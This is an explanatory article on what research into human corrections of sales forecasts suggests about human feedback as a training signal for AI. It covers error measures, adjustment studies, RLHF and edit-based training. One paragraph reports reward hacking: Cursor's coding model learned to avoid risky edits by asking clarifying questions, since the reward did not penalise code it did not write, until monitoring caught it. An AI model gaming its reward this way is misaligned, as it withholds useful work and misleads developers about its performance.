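# What decades of human corrections to forecasts imply for human feedback as a training signal

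## How people correct forecasts and how AI systems learn from people

Judgmental adjustment means changing a software-generated forecast by hand. Manufacturers and retailers routinely do this to the sales forecasts they use to plan production and stock. In AI development, human feedback means the judgements and corrections that people make on a model's answers, which developers use to train the model further. In both practices, a machine makes the first attempt and a person tries to improve on it.

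When someone corrects a sales forecast, the actual sales figure arrives some weeks later, so anyone who kept both versions of the forecast can check whether the correction helped. Researchers have done this since at least 1986, when Mathews and Diamantopoulos began publishing on a British healthcare company (*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, 2024). Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in one framework (*Forecast value added in demand planning*, 2024). Human feedback on AI has no comparable history of being scored against outcomes.

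### One product through a monthly round

Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed forecasting at the British subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company over fifteen years. When they began in 2004, three logistics managers forecast monthly demand for about 350 stock keeping units (SKUs), the individual products that a company counts and forecasts separately. The managers forecast two months ahead to suit the factories' production planning.

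For one of those products, such as a medicine for cattle, a logistics manager first cleans the sales history. Sales understate demand in months when the product ran out, so the manager corrects those figures using data on orders. The software then fits a trend to the cleaned figures, usually to two years of them at most, and extends it forward to produce the system forecast. This forecast uses only past demand, so it does not account for a coming tender or a competitor's next move.

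The company then reviewed the forecasts in 17 product-group meetings a month. The product manager proposed changes and the forecaster could object. Colleagues from market research, finance and the commercial side also attended. For each product, the group either kept the forecast or changed it. The change is the adjustment, and the forecast at the end of the meeting is the final forecast. The groups changed 62.3% of the forecasts they reviewed. The meetings took about 80 hours of managers' time every month.

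Officially, the managers adjusted forecasts for market intelligence, which is one kind of private information, meaning something the corrector knows that was not among the system's inputs. In practice, they were less strict. In one meeting, they looked for a reason behind every movement in the last three months of a sales curve. Someone attributed a strong November to a seasonal habit of wholesalers, then conceded that the habit hadn't appeared the year before. The forecasters had often already changed the software's forecast before the meeting, by dropping older data or by dragging the trend line with a mouse until it "looked right".

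Other companies also relied on judgement in their forecasts. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, cites a survey in which 55.6% of company forecasts combined statistics with judgement and another 15.6% used judgement alone. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) still describes review by planners as a common second step, though it proposes having an AI agent make the revisions.

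### The record each forecast leaves

Once sales are known, each case consists of a system forecast, a final forecast and an outcome. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an article on adjustments in four companies, gives an example in which the software forecasts 600 units, the planners raise that to 650, and the company sells 580.

The planners adjusted the forecast by +50 units, but the needed change (the outcome minus the system forecast) was −20. An adjustment in the wrong direction is called a wrong-sided adjustment. This one increased the error from 20 units to 70, so the forecast value added, which is the reduction in error from system forecast to final forecast, was −50 units. As a percentage of the outcome, the error rose from 3.4% to 12.1%. The mean of such percentages over many cases is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). The median (MdAPE)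 is less sensitive to a few very large errors.

Measuring whether a correction improved a forecast requires a record of the original. The pharmaceutical company had kept only the reworked forecasts that went into the meetings, so Fildes and Goodwin rebuilt the software's forecasts with a similar program and 24 months of past data. The rebuilt forecasts had a median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) of 14.8%, against 14.5% for the managers' reworked versions. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the software might have done better with a longer history. The managers could not have known this from their own files. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 44% of forecasters said that they reviewed whether their interventions improved accuracy.

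Newer designs are meant to close the gap. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) specifies a pharmaceutical forecasting system that must keep the original value with every adjustment, though it reports no results from real use. The system must also record stock shortages, because sales fall short of demand when stock runs out, which can make an upward adjustment look worse than it was. Even in forecasting, outcomes need checking before they are used to score adjustments.

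### Preference labels and reward models

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that the model also tends to reproduce whatever was in the text, including harmful material. Developers therefore train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person, the annotator, marks which is better. This mark is called a preference label, and it sometimes includes a strength, such as "slightly" or "much" better. Developers ask for comparisons partly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

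Labels cover only the answers that somebody compared. To score new answers, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes as the backbone of reward modelling. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

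P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose a = 2 and b = 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 of 100 labels would favour A. Training shifts the scores to make the labels people gave more probable. The gap between the scores widens a little if the annotator chose A and shrinks if the annotator chose B. The adjustment is about 2.7 times as strong for B, because the prediction was further off. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

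The formula does not include outcomes. A gap of 1 between the scores of A and B reflects how often people pick A over B, whether they pick it because it is correct or because it sounds confident. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, including answers no person has read.

A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a separate reward model. It keeps the same formula but scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under a frozen earlier copy. Training on a pair widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers.

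The best-documented recent collection of labels is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, recruited through the firms Scale AI and Translated. Annotators with relevant degrees judged answers to science questions, and annotators with work experience in software judged answers to programming questions. Three to five annotators rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and explained their rating in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but could not use language models.

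For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. In the remaining pairs, they averaged the three. If five annotators answer −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, the last two answers are discarded and the pair enters the data as −2, the rounded average of the other three. This procedure selects for agreement, whereas a forecaster with sales figures could have checked which of the five had been right.

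Commercial collection is less transparent. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and typically runs for six weeks, and buyers discard much of the first batches. Even when labelers compare answers on a fine scale, most developers reduce each label to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Ordinary users also supply labels when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side or a thumbs-up button, although some companies use those clicks only for evaluation.

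### Edits

An edit is a person's rewrite of an AI draft, stored with the original draft. It is the form of feedback closest to a forecast adjustment. Learning from edits predates today's chatbots built on large language models. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, traces the use of corrected machine translations for training back to at least 2014.

When someone asks a writing assistant for an email, changes two sentences of the draft and sends it, the log holds the request, the draft and the edited text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes ways a developer can train a model on such a log. The simplest is to fine-tune the model to produce the edited text in response to that request. Another is to treat the draft and the edited text as a preference pair, with the edited text as the preferred one.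 A third is to count the changes and train the model to keep that count low.

The choice matters when people stop editing halfway. A half-repaired email makes a poor target because the model learns to imitate its remaining faults, but it may still be better than the draft, and the model can learn that from the pair. Both uses assume that the edit was an improvement. Misra and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that users edit for their own purposes and have a stake in the result, whereas hired annotators usually need quality checks. The argument is plausible, but their experiments used simulated users, so they could not test it on real ones. Sales planners also have a stake in their forecasts, and the assumption can be tested against their records.

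Hired annotators can also produce before-and-after pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked and give reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and each rewrite yielded a pair. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices between two answers or on complete rewrites.

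### AI feedback and checkable tasks

People now supply only part of the training signal. In AI feedback, a language model provides the preference labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, uses a large model instead of annotators so that experiments can be larger and others can repeat them. AI feedback is attractive mainly because it is cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. They then trained three open models, spending the same amount on each kind of example.

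Up to $1,000, the synthetic data matched or beat every human source. At $13,000, the human labels from HelpSteer3 overtook the best synthetic result on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but on summarisation human data never caught up. These results compare whole datasets rather than labels alone, because a model wrote the synthetic prompts and answers as well as labelling them. Another language model decided which answers won. Banerjee and colleagues had two of their own team judge 50 comparisons per task, and the model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. On summaries, the two people agreed only 60% of the time.

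Other tasks need no judge. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or test whether a reply uses only lower-case letters as instructed. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, some built on real codebases with large sets of tests. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without such checks.

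The exact mix of feedback used to train the latest models is unknown outside the companies, according to Lambert. It still includes human labels. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, even though these companies had the strongest models for the job. But automatic checks tend to replace human judgement on tasks where an outcome is available, which leaves people judging stories, explanations and advice, where their judgements are hardest to score.

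### One use against many

A forecast adjustment is used once, whereas a training correction changes what the model does in every later case. The planners who raised the forecast from 600 to 650 made it worse for one product in one month, and the system calculated its next forecast from the sales history, without their adjustment. If the company had trained its software on that adjustment, the software might have started adding about 8% to the forecast for every product with a similar history, including products that nobody had reviewed.

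Cursor has described an effect of this kind in its coding model. The company retrains the model on the behaviour of live users, such as whether they keep an edit it suggests, and can ship a new version as often as every five hours, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. The model learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor reports that the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if the company had not seen the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

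A correction used to train an AI system can affect many later answers, so it matters more that it is right than it does for a forecast adjustment that expires after a month. Yet researchers have spent decades scoring the short-lived kind, and their records show which adjustments made forecasts more accurate and which made them less so. Because a written answer differs from a sales figure, only measurements on the labels and edits people give AI systems can show whether these help and harm under the same conditions.

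## When a correction reduces error

Whether an adjustment helps or harms depends on how it compares with the change the forecast needed. Gilliland's *FVA* (2013) defines forecast value added, a term from business forecasting, as the change in a performance measure attributable to one step or participant in the forecasting process. In his sample report, a naive forecast, which just repeats the last period's sales, has a MAPE of 50%. The software's forecast has a MAPE of 40%, and the managers' final forecast has 42%. The software reduced the error by 10 percentage points, and the managers then increased it by 2. Anyone who compared only the final forecast with the naive one would see an 8-point improvement and miss that the managers had made the software's forecast worse.

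### A single adjustment

Let d be the needed change and a the adjustment. The absolute error is |d| before the adjustment and |d − a| after it. The error falls only if a has the same sign as d and is less than twice its size. An adjustment of exactly 2d overshoots the outcome by as much as the system forecast missed it, so the error stays the same.

In the earlier example, where the planners raised a forecast of 600 to 650 and sales came to 580, a = +50 and d = −20, so no increase of any size could have helped. If the company had sold 700 units instead, d would have been +100, and any increase of less than 200 would have reduced the error:

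| Adjustment | Final forecast | Error (100 before) | Value added | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 570 | 130 | −30 | Wrong-sided |
| +60 | 660 | 40 | +60 | Insufficient |
| +150 | 750 | 50 | +50 | Excessive, but helpful |
| +250 | 850 | 150 | −50 | Excessive and harmful |

An insufficient adjustment always reduces error, however small it is. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) classified 7,405 adjustments at three manufacturers as insufficient (about 40%), excessive (29%) or wrong-sided (32%). The insufficient ones lowered the percentage error by a median of 17 points, and the wrong-sided ones raised it by 14. The excessive ones lowered it by only 3, because some were below the break-even point of 2d and others were above it.

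### Many adjustments and the best multiplier

For a whole set of adjustments, the algebra is simplest with squared error, which also gives large misses more weight. An adjustment reduces the squared error by

d² − (d − a)² = 2ad − a²

For the planners who went from 600 to 650, this is 2 × 50 × (−20) − 50² = −4,500, which matches the rise in squared error from 400 to 4,900. Averaged over many cases, the reduction is positive only if

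R = mean(ad) / mean(a²) > 1/2

R is roughly the change the forecasts needed for each unit of adjustment, with large adjustments counting most. If R is 1, the adjustments are about the right size overall. If R is 0, the adjustments have no linear relationship to the change needed. If R is negative, the planners tend to move forecasts the wrong way.

Now suppose the company applies only a fraction k of every adjustment. The mean squared error then falls by

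mean(a²) × (2kR − k²)

This is largest when k = R. The best multiplier for the adjustments is therefore R, the same ratio that determines whether they help when applied in full.

If a set of adjustments has a mean square of 10,000, so that a typical one is around 100 units, and R is 0.4, then the mean of ad is 4,000. Making the adjustments in full raises the mean squared error by 10,000 − 8,000, or 2,000. Scaling them by 0.4 lowers it by 3,200 − 1,600, or 1,600, so the company should add 40 units when a planner asks for 100 extra.

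A company that saw only the increase of 2,000 might ban the adjustments and lose the possible gain of 1,600. Whenever R is between 0 and one half, a correction increases error if applied in full but still carries usable information.

The multiplier need not be exact. Halving the adjustments in this example would lower the mean squared error by 1,500. This rule of thumb goes back to 1990, when Blattberg and Hoch proposed averaging the manager's forecast with the model's. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, plotted the errors of final forecasts against the adjustments at a consumer-goods distributor and found that a straight line through them would come very close to this rule. If R is exactly one half, making the adjustments in full leaves the mean squared error unchanged, but halving them lowers it.

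A multiplier estimated from old records works only while planners keep making the same kind of mistake. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) warns that such a statistical correction can make forecasts worse by correcting for biases that no longer exist. A single multiplier also shrinks every adjustment by the same proportion, whether it is a well-founded change for a large new order or a hunch.

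Nobody can calculate R without outcomes, and most edits and preference labels have none. A developer who trains a model to reproduce people's edits accepts them in full, which is loosely comparable to setting k = 1. The forecasting algebra is a reason to check that choice, but it does not determine the right multiplier for a piece of text.

### Percentages, means and medians

Companies usually express forecast errors as percentages of the outcome, which penalises over-forecasting when sales turn out to be low. There is no limit to the percentage error of an over-forecast, but an under-forecast can't be more than 100% wrong. If the forecast is 50 and sales are 10, the error is 400%, whereas if the forecast is 10 and sales are 50, the same miss of 40 units is an error of 80%.

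Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, give an example in which demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50. The forecast with the smallest expected error in units is 30, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE. A company that scores its planners by MAPE will therefore tend to overrate their cuts to forecasts and underrate their increases.

Davydenko and Fildes also examined 4,779 adjustments at a European maker of household and personal care products. The adjustments raised the MAPE from 47.9% to 56.9% but lowered the median error from 25.0% to 20.0%. A few products with very low sales can dominate the mean, while the median is unaffected by the size of the worst errors. For the upward adjustments alone, trimming 2% of the cases lowered the MAPE of the final forecasts from 61.5% to 40.6%.

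Davydenko and Fildes recommend a relative measure instead. For each product i, divide the mean absolute error of the final forecasts by that of the system forecasts, and call the result qᵢ. With nᵢ forecasts for each product, the average relative mean absolute error is

AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ nᵢ ln qᵢ / Σ nᵢ )

A value below 1 means that the adjustments reduced error on average. The formula is a weighted geometric mean, so if planners halve the error for one product and double it for another, with the same number of forecasts for each, the result is 1. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would suggest that the adjustments had increased error.

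On the household-products data, AvgRelMAE was 0.90, so the adjustments reduced errors by about 10%. The measure never divides by sales, which removes the distortion from low outcomes. However, it needs several forecasts per product, and it gives a cheap product as much weight as an expensive one if the company has forecast both equally often. Vandeput (2021), in *Data Science for Supply Chain Forecasting*, advises companies to use weighted measures when they want to focus on their most critical products. Because AvgRelMAE uses absolute errors, a few very large mistakes affect it less than they affect R, so the two measures can give conflicting results for the same adjustments.

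### Small adjustments and chosen cases

An adjustment can't change the absolute error by more than its own size, so someone who adds 5 units to a forecast of 600 can't do much damage, even if they are guessing. A fair number of successes isn't strong evidence of skill either. If a planner tossed a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 5 units, nearly half of the changes would reduce the error, provided that the system forecast was usually off by more than a few units. At the household-products company, 57.1% of adjustments improved the forecast. With so many cases, this is clearly better than chance, but the margin is small for work that takes up so much of managers' time.

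Banning small adjustments would save some of that time, but when Fildes and colleagues simulated a ban on the smallest half of adjustments, the forecasts did not become more accurate overall. Many of the small adjustments were at least in the right direction.

People also choose which forecasts to adjust, which makes comparisons between adjusted and unadjusted forecasts unreliable. At a retailer in the same research, planners lowered forecasts that were unusually poor, cutting their MAPE from 40.9% to 28.5%. That was still higher than the 19.3% for forecasts they left alone, so comparing only the final errors could make the adjustments look harmful.

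Comparing each forecast before and after its adjustment avoids this mistake. It does not show whether planners would have improved the forecasts they left alone, where they may have had nothing to add. Users of a writing assistant also choose which drafts to edit, so comparing edited with unedited texts would probably mislead in the same way.

The retailer's upward adjustments looked far worse, partly because its planners were often estimating a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, rather than expected sales. Fildes and Goodwin learned that the planners did this so that shops would not run out. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 as a safety margin. If the shops then sold 500, the forecast would count as 50 units too high, even if the extra stock had been a sensible precaution. The planners had never defined what their "forecasts" were meant to predict, so colleagues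 could easily mistake the padded figures for expected sales.

### Objections to forecast value added

*A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added* (de Kok, 2023) proposes changing the formula for forecast value added (FVA) and its underlying error measure, and separating forecasts whose errors behave differently. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) suggests using FVA once, to show overconfident planners how they are doing, and then dropping it. Doherty works for Lokad, which sells software for automating supply-chain decisions. The journal *Foresight* published his article alongside five commentaries, with titles such as "FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable".

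Doherty mainly objects that the measure cannot distinguish insight from luck. If a marketing manager raises the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, and demand then rises for an unrelated reason, the manager still gets the credit. The usual reply is to measure for longer. Vandeput recommends scoring over many forecasting cycles because anyone can be lucky now and then, and Gilliland warns against acting on differences that may be due to chance.

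This answers half of the objection, because repeated scoring can separate skill from luck. Over a long record, a planner who guesses at random will have an R close to zero. But scoring cannot show that the slogan sold the apples. To show that, a company needs to know why people made each adjustment. In a 2025 debate hosted by Lokad, Jeff Baker, a supply-chain consultant who teaches at MIT, argued that planners should state their assumptions and check them against events the following month.

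Baker's opponent, Lokad's founder Joannes Vermorel, objected that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily make more money. If a supplier imposes a minimum order, a forecast that is 90% accurate may lead to the same purchase as one that is 60% accurate. Baker cited a survey of eight consumer-goods companies, which estimated that a 1% reduction in forecast error was worth $1.7 million per billion dollars of revenue from less over-forecasting, and about another $1 million from less under-forecasting. Both can be right, because better forecasts may pay on average even though many individual improvements change no decision.

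Vermorel also dislikes relying on single-number forecasts. He would rather estimate a probability for every possible level of demand, and he doubts salespeople will ever edit such distributions by hand. The retailer's informal safety margins suggest he has a point about what planners need. But a before-and-after comparison doesn't require single-number forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes note their ratio also works with other measures, such as the average width of a prediction interval (the range within which a forecaster expects the outcome to fall).

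Doherty further expects that scoring departments on value added will tempt them to make needless changes in the hope of earning credit. The bedding company Tempur-Pedic had the opposite experience, according to Gilliland. It stopped requiring its salespeople to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer. They then made fewer frivolous adjustments. This is a single case reported by the measure's best-known advocate, and the company began keeping score at the same time as it allowed people to leave a forecast alone.

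## The size and direction of corrections in company forecasts

Between 1986 and 1992, Brian Mathews and Adamantios Diamantopoulos published four studies of one British healthcare company. The first, *Managerial intervention in forecasting*, examined 281 products. A smoothing model forecast sales from a weighted average of past sales, and managers then revised the forecasts. The managers improved more forecasts than they damaged, and the errors became smaller and less variable, but there was some sign that the revisions increased bias, the tendency of forecasts to miss in the same direction.

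The later studies had similar results. According to the literature review in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, the managers' changes improved accuracy overall but introduced an optimism bias, a systematic tendency to overestimate sales. The managers were good at finding the inaccurate forecasts, and their large changes helped more often than their small ones.

*Judgemental revision of sales forecasts* (Mathews and Diamantopoulos, 1992) compared forecasts that managers had revised with those they had left alone. If managers choose the worst forecasts to revise, this comparison makes their revisions look less effective than they are.

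All four studies cover the same company, and the gains were sometimes marginal. No one assembled a comparable record from several companies until fourteen years later.

### Four companies

Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin, Michael Lawrence and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos collected 66,068 cases from four companies. Each case had a system forecast, a final forecast and an outcome. The companies were the pharmaceutical subsidiary with the 17 monthly review meetings, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer.

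| Company | Cases | Products | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals (monthly) | 5,165 | 213 | 63% |
| Food (monthly) | 2,360 | 296 | 92% |
| Household products (monthly) | 2,803 | 244 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group (weekly) | 12,400 | 191 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group (weekly) | 43,340 | 592 | 8% |

Planners adjusted 19% of the forecasts in the whole sample, but this figure mostly reflects the retailer, which supplied 84% of the cases. Fildes and Goodwin report that the retailer had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. Four people could not have reviewed most of these. The three manufacturers adjusted about 70% of their forecasts.

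Unless otherwise noted, the percentages given here for the four companies come from a 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues, which contains their detailed results. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), the journal article, reports the same broad pattern. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four companies, large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, and planners moved forecasts in the wrong direction more often when they raised them than when they cut them.

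The researchers looked only at forecasts for the next month or week, and they left out cases with sales or system forecasts below 10 units. They also had to treat the retailer separately. Its upward adjustments roughly doubled the MAPE, but its "forecasts" often included a safety margin of stock.

### Upward and downward adjustments

At the manufacturers, planners made bigger changes when they raised forecasts than when they cut them. The median increase was 20.2% of the system forecast and the median cut was 13.8%. The means were much further apart, at 57.5% and 21.7%, because a few increases were very large. Increases have no upper limit, whereas a forecast can't be cut by more than 100%.

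The results also differed by direction:

| Manufacturers only | Upward (4,013 cases) | Downward (3,392 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| MdAPE, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Median bias before | 9.8% too low | 14.0% too high |
| Median bias after | 9.4% too high | 2.2% too low |
| Insufficient | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| Excessive | 32.0% | 25.2% |
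| Wrong-sided | 34.4% | 28.3% |

The bias figures suggest that planners knew which forecasts needed changing. The forecasts they raised had typically been too low, and the ones they cut had been too high. The forecasts they left alone were almost unbiased, at 1.4% too high, and had a lower median error (13.6%) than either group they changed. At the healthcare company, Mathews and Diamantopoulos had seen the same skill in choosing which forecasts to change.

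Planners were much worse at judging how far to raise a forecast than how far to cut it. Their increases turned a typical shortfall of 9.8% into a typical excess of 9.4%, so those forecasts were about as biased as before, but now too high. Their cuts removed nearly all of the bias in the others.

Fildes and colleagues also estimated how much weight the adjustments deserved by removing outliers and fitting an equation that predicted sales from the system forecast and the adjustment. The best weight, which serves the same purpose as the best multiplier for squared error, was about 0.45 for increases and 0.99 for cuts. The increases should have been less than half as large, while the cuts were about the right size overall.

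Upward and downward adjustments together lowered the manufacturers' MAPE by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward adjustments and keeping the downward ones would have lowered it by over 20 points, but that figure appears to cover only the forecasts that planners would still have changed. Averaged over all 7,405 cases, including those that would have reverted to the system forecast, the improvement is about 9 points. This is still well over twice what the planners achieved, although MAPE makes downward adjustments look better than they are.

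Planners' cuts helped partly because the system forecasts were poor. For the products whose forecasts planners lowered, repeating the last month's sales would have given a MAPE of 41.4%, better than the system's 46.9%. The companies' software used dated methods that nobody had tuned to the data, so some of the planners' improvement came from correcting errors that a better system would have avoided.

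### Adjustments in the wrong direction

About a third of the upward adjustments at the manufacturers should have been cuts, or should not have been made at all. These wrong-sided increases did more damage than any other kind of adjustment, raising the percentage error by a median of 22 points and a mean of 44. Wrong-sided cuts raised it by 11 points on both measures. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that preventing half of the wrong-sided increases would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points, and that preventing wrong-sided cuts would have helped much less.

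Delayed promotions can't explain most wrong-sided adjustments. A planner might raise March's forecast for a promotion that only lifts sales in April, and the March adjustment would count as wrong-sided even though the planner was right about the promotion. If this were common, planners who repeated the adjustment the next month should rarely have been wrong again. Fildes and colleagues found that 33.0% of the adjustments made in the month after a wrong-sided one were also wrong-sided, about the same as the overall rate of 31.6%. Among increases that followed a wrong-sided adjustment, the figure was 43.3%.

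The latest change in sales was a better guide to which adjustments would improve accuracy. When planners adjusted in the same direction as that change, they lowered the MdAPE by 6.1 points after a rise and 12.1 after a fall. When they adjusted against it, accuracy barely changed. Fildes and colleagues suspect that the event behind the adjustment had often already begun to affect sales and then continued to do so. They did not test this, and it is equally possible that the system forecasts were slow to follow changes in sales, in which case adjusting in the same direction would help regardless of what the planner knew.

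### Why the mean and the median disagree

Upward adjustments at the manufacturers raised the mean percentage error by more than 10 points but lowered the median, because the typical adjustment made the forecast slightly better while a small number made the error much worse.

Suppose planners raise the forecasts for five products from 100 units to 130. Four of the products sell 125 units and the fifth sells 20. For each of the four, the error falls from 20% to 4%. For the fifth, it rises from 400% to 550%. The median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) therefore falls from 20% to 4%, but the mean (MAPE) rises from 96% to 113%. The total error in units falls from 180 to 130, so the company's forecasts improve overall.

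The distortion mostly affects increases, because sales tend to be low when an increase fails and high when a cut fails. Davydenko and colleagues show that leaving out products with very low sales doesn't solve this, since many of the remaining errors are still larger than the sales. Fildes and colleagues had left out such products and trimmed the most extreme 2% of values, but their MAPE for increases still rose.

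A measure that doesn't divide by the outcome can show how much of the apparent harm is real. At one consumer-goods company, Davydenko and colleagues found that upward adjustments left the MAPE almost unchanged (26.0% before, 26.1% after). But when they compared each product's average error in units, upward adjustments had reduced it by about 12% and downward adjustments by about 20%. This may be the same firm as the household-products maker in the four-company study, measured in a better way, since the data cover the same period and a similar number of products.

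At that company, at least, increases were worth making, though less so than cuts. The four-company figures don't show whether the other manufacturers' increases did more harm than good when measured in units. They do show that increases overshot, because the median bias and the estimated weight of 0.45 also support that conclusion, and neither depends on a few extreme percentages.

### Small and large adjustments

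Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments into small and large at the median size for each company and direction. The large ones were in the right direction more often. At the manufacturers, 55% of small increases and 74% of large ones were in the right direction, as were 63% of small cuts and 79% of large ones.

The direction of an adjustment matters more than it may seem. An adjustment in the wrong direction always adds its full size to the error, while one in the right direction reduces the error by its full size only if it doesn't overshoot.

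Imagine 100 increases of 50 units each. If 74 of them have the right sign, the other 26 add 1,300 units of error. The 74 must win back at least that much, or about 18 units each, which is 35% of their size. If only 55 have the right sign, the other 45 add 2,250 units, and each of the 55 must win back 41 units, or 82% of its size. The same arithmetic for all four groups gives:

| Adjustment | In the right direction | Average gain needed to break even, as a share of adjustment size |
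|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 82% |
| Large increase | 74% | 35% |
| Small cut | 63% | 59% |
| Large cut | 79% | 27% |

(The calculation measures error in units and assumes that adjustments within a group are about the same size.)

Large adjustments can therefore overshoot and still improve accuracy on average. If a forecast needs to rise by 35 units and the planner adds 50, the error falls from 35 to 15, a gain of 20 units, or 40% of the adjustment. That is enough to offset the losses from wrong-direction adjustments in a group where 74% have the right sign, but far too little where only 55% do. A planner who makes small increases has almost no room to overshoot.

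Fildes and colleagues found that planners tended to overshoot more when they made larger adjustments, which left more bias in the final forecasts. They thought planners overweighted information more when they believed it was more important. Large adjustments brought the largest gains, but because of this bias they also left the most room for improvement. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports that Trapero and colleagues found something similar at a manufacturer in 2013. Adjustments for sales promotions could improve accuracy there, but planners often made them too large.

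The usual explanation for the better record of large adjustments is that planners need a good reason to make one. Fildes and Goodwin point out that a large change is risky for a planner, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, whereas a planner who has heard only a vague rumour will hedge with a small one. This is plausible, but the four-company data don't include the planners' reasons. Fildes and colleagues used the size of an adjustment as a proxy for the reliability of the information behind it, so their results can't show whether reliable information caused the better record.

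Edits to AI drafts also differ in size, and a developer could easily sort them by how much of the text they change. By analogy with forecasting, a person who rewrites a whole paragraph might have a better reason than one who swaps a word. This depends on whether large edits take enough effort or risk enough reputation that people consider them carefully first. The finding about direction is harder to apply, because an edit to a sentence doesn't move it up or down as a correction moves a forecast.

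### Later evidence on direction and size

Researchers who returned to the pharmaceutical subsidiary found a similar asymmetry. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* summarises the long study by Fildes and Goodwin, which found that large cuts improved forecasts, while increases, especially small ones, made them less accurate on average.

*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) reports that planners misjudged the size of upward adjustments but not downward ones. It proposes a method that uses planners only for what they do well. The method performed about as well as more traditional ones, and in an online experiment it cut the time people spent planning by 38%.

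Timing may also matter. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Van den Broeke and colleagues tracked adjustments to the same forecasts as the date of sale approached. The adjustments became larger and more often upward, but they did not consistently make the forecasts more accurate. Planners presumably know more as the date gets closer, so in this case larger adjustments were not a reliable sign of better information.

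### Pharmaceutical forecasts in many countries

Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee studied a much more centralised arrangement. A pharmaceutical company based in the Netherlands produced system forecasts at its head office and sent them to managers in 37 countries, who could change them. *Managing Sales Forecasters* (De Bruijn and Franses, 2012) summarises the results, which cover more than 30,000 cases from October 2004 to October 2006. The managers changed about 90% of the forecasts and raised the forecast in 54% of cases.

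Franses and Legerstee (2009) could account for about 44% of the variation in the size of managers' adjustments, and could predict their direction to some extent. The main predictor was the managers' own previous adjustments, which suggests habit. If managers were responding only to news that the system lacked, such as a tender announced last week, their adjustments should have been much harder to predict from past data. But a regular event that the system ignored could also make adjustments predictable, so predictability alone doesn't prove that an adjustment was useless.

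A year later, they scored the same forecasts against sales. By root mean squared error, the managers' forecasts were essentially no better than the system's. The managers departed too far from the system forecast, and a weighted combination of the two was much more accurate than either. This matches the algebra for a best multiplier of about one half.

De Bruijn and Franses then examined a German pharmaceutical company that sells worldwide. They had forecasts for 11,432 products, made three months ahead between 2009 and May 2012, but the records were poor. Some managers had entered a forecast in thousands of units and the sales in millions. Cleaning the data took two months and left 2,472 products and 67 forecasters.

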